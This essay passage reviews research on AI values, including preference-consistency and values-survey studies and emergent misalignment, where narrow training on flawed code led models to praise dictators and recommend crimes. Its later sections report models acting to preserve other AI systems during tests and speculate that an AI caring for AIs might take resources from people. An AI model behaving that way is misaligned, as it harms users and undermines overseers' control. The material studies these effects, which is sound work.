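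Across 16 combinations of model and setting, an average of 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. The models picked the higher of two rungs on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time, but their choices followed that order less reliably when each rung was compared with something unrelated.

Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency did not rise steadily with model size. For some models, they also compared immediate answers with answers given after the model wrote out its reasoning.

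| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | Sequences passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model did better with reasoning than either of the larger ones did without it, and the middle-sized model beat the largest both with and without reasoning. Outside that family, the gains from reasoning were small, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

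The test is strict, since one reversal in six steps is enough to fail. If each step had an independent 92 per cent chance of avoiding a reversal, only about 61 per cent of sequences would pass, which is close to the study's average. A model could therefore avoid reversals at most steps and still do badly. The test is also lenient in one way. A model that never chose any rung of a ladder would score seven zeros and pass, because the scores never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from rung to rung, so some of its consistency may reflect fixed opinions about the outside statements.

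The two studies therefore disagree less about how orderly today's models' preferences are than about whether greater capability makes them more orderly. Both found preferences with a clear direction but considerable inconsistency. The range of models tested may explain part of the disagreement. *Utility Engineering* included some very small models, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the gap between those and GPT-4o is very large.

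Consistency also varied with the subject. With reasoning switched on, 89 per cent of sequences about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce human disagreement and so are least consistent where their training texts conflict. The evidence for this is thin, because only four ladders were about life and species and three about personal freedom. If the suggestion is right, an AI that later examined its own values would start from values that left many questions open.

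### Models and people on one map

Neither study compared the models with ordinary people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, using 242 questions from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave has about 95,000 human respondents. They put the questions to 106 models in 625 imagined situations that differed in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They then converted every answer into scores on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include power, tradition and benevolence. Each person's scores form a point in a ten-dimensional space, while each model's scores across the situations form a cloud of points.

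Most of the models lie close together and outside the range of the human groups. The average distance between people in this space is 0.527, while the leading closed models averaged 0.984 from the human mean and the open ones 0.752. The table gives results for some individual models, with the spread of each model's answers.

| Model | Distance from the human mean | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
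| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | 0.221 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 |

As the last two rows show, a few models were about as close to the human mean as people typically are to each other, or closer. The researchers also compared whole clouds, using a distance that accounts for both position and shape. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even their nearest country. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from a difference in average position. Most leading models were closest to the rarest human type, the roughly 10.5 per cent of respondents who scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

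Eleven of 21 representative models each gave answers that varied less than those of any national group. This is limited evidence of a cluster, because a single person who answered the same questions in 625 situations would probably also vary less than a nation of different people. The closeness of models from rival companies is better evidence, though their shared training limits what one can infer from that too.

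Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the cluster mainly to alignment training, in which developers reward answers that people approve of. They argue that this pushes models towards an idealised extreme instead of the human average. Their comparisons of models before and after such training partly support this explanation. Training made the answers more concentrated and shifted them, but in different directions for different model families. That looks more like the result of developers' choices than like all models converging on the same values.

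They also suggest that limited memory forces a model to compress its training text into general patterns, including patterns of judgement, and that larger models form tighter clusters as a result. Their averages fit this poorly, since the answers of the open models, many of them small, had a spread of 0.110, compared with 0.159 for the closed models. They reply that each smaller model's answers are concentrated, but that the models are scattered over several places on the map.

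Benevolence and universalism are the Schwartz values closest to concern for other minds. Both changed little when the imagined situations put models under pressure, while power, stimulation and hedonism changed most. But in two small models, prompts alone moved more than half of the value scores that the researchers tried to shift. A model's w, the weight it gives to what other minds want, may therefore be fairly steady across situations and still change when someone asks the model to play a different character.

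### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training can also change the character in ways no one intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the model must have learned something from the apparent purpose of writing the code.

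In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data and with reinforcement learning. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so bad data does more than undo safety training. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the models associated with a toxic character. Strengthening or weakening this pattern controlled the misalignment more than anything else they tested.

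### Why the broad change is easier to learn

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who is writing them. Suppose that, before the extra training, it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an assistant that is malicious about everything, and 1 in 1,000,000 to one that is malicious about code but decent otherwise. These numbers are invented, but human writing does contain many more characters of the first kind than the second. Both hypotheses predict flawed code equally well, so each example raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the first remains 100 times as likely as the second however many examples the model sees. If the code is for a security course, the model can attribute it to a helpful teacher instead of a malicious assistant.

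The bad advice may instead arise without such an inference, if the training changes the internal numbers that help the model write bad code and some of these numbers happen to affect everything else it does. The link between bad code and bad advice could then form during training, while the first explanation requires it to exist beforehand.

Nadaf tested the explanations on one model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity showed how it represented the speaker, apart from the content of the answer. Across four unrelated subjects, including computer code, these differences pointed in similar directions, overlapping about 657 times as much as random ones would. This structure existed before any of the harmful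 training.

Blocking these directions throughout the extra training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking random ones left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Training on bad data therefore seems to use a representation of character that the model already has.

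The experiment has important weaknesses. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the difference between malicious and educational code in the model's answers. If anything, the educational versions produced slightly more misalignment, although the expected difference appeared weakly in the first step of training. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the structure came from human writing or from the assistant training.

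Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by changing the training schedule. They found no strong case in which a model learned the bad task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This supports the idea that the broad change is easier to reach, but it doesn't prove that no narrow solution exists.

### Attractors in value space or characters from text

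Emergent misalignment looks like an attractor in one respect, because training on different data changes models in similar ways. Nadaf compared models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. Their internal changes had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. But the misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model to good behaviour with only a few hundred harmless examples.

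Neither result shows a model returning to a character by itself after someone has pushed it away from that character. In this respect, the models look more like the robot with the vase, which follows whatever instructions it received last, than like the ball in the valley.

The kind of misalignment also suggests that the model is acting like a fictional character. A villain in a story might well praise dictators to a stranger, but a capable agent that had come to want power for its own sake would have no reason to, since this would only make people suspicious. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features behind the change with a million web documents. The strongest matches were about villains, domination and deliberate harm.

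Vetter and colleagues found that training models on human-written documents about villains did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers based on the same content did. A plausible reason is that malicious answers to users' questions train a model to treat the assistant as a villain, rather than just to know that villains exist, as stories do. Human text may thus supply the characters a model can imitate, and later training may determine which one it imitates.

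The result still matters for safety, because a system that consistently plays a villain and controls real equipment can do as much damage as one with villainous goals. The two explanations may also be compatible. If developers build AIs from human text, and that text makes a few characters much easier to learn than all others, then training will tend to produce minds with those characters. The characters would be attractors in that sense, even if not every intelligent agent would arrive at them by reasoning.

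The parts of a character seem to change together, which matters for forecasting w. Christiano's argument that a mind with many preferences has many chances to be slightly kind requires those preferences to be fairly independent. If training on a few thousand examples of bad code can make a model hostile to people on many unrelated subjects, its preferences are not very independent. The weights that models give to other minds might then form two groups, positive for helpful characters and negative for hostile ones. The average w could be near zero even if few models were indifferent.

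The number of systems in each group would depend on developers' data and on how well they test the results. Current experiments can't determine that number for systems that later revise their own values.

### When copies of Claude talk to each other

Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models (2025) describes a different kind of attractor, which Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Researchers let two copies of Claude talk freely, with little instruction about what to discuss. The conversations usually turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude, then to spiritual themes. Many ended in short poetic phrases, emoji or near silence.

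A small habit could produce this if each copy kept responding to the other's last message. Suppose each reply moves the tone a tenth of the remaining distance towards warmth and wonder. After 30 replies, the tone will have moved about 96 per cent of the way, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. The same habit would be hard to notice in a conversation with a human, who would keep changing the subject.

The conversation moves towards the end state, but the model's parameters stay the same, and the next user who asks for help with a tax return gets an ordinary assistant. To infer a final goal, we would want to see Claude give up something else to have such conversations, or arrange the world so that more of them took place. Their friendly tone is also weak evidence about w, since two systems can exchange thanks indefinitely without either doing anything for the other.

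### Protecting other AI systems

In March 2026 researchers reported that language models had acted to preserve other AI systems during tests. A model might do this because it cares what happens to other AIs, which would be evidence of a positive w for at least some minds. It might also be imitating loyal colleagues, or fictional machines that stand by each other. It might have learned a general caution about destroying valuable things, in which case it would protect a database or a rare manuscript just as readily. Or it might expect the other system to be useful later.

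Experiments that vary what is under threat would help separate these explanations. If a model protected a database as often as an AI, we would not need concern for minds to explain its behavior. If it protected only systems that could help with its task, usefulness would be a better explanation. If it protected an AI that had conflicting goals and could offer it nothing, that would be stronger evidence of real concern, although the model could still be playing a generous character.

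A superintelligence that really cared about other AIs might still not care about people. If those AIs wanted the land and energy that people use, its concern for the AIs would give it a reason to take them from people.
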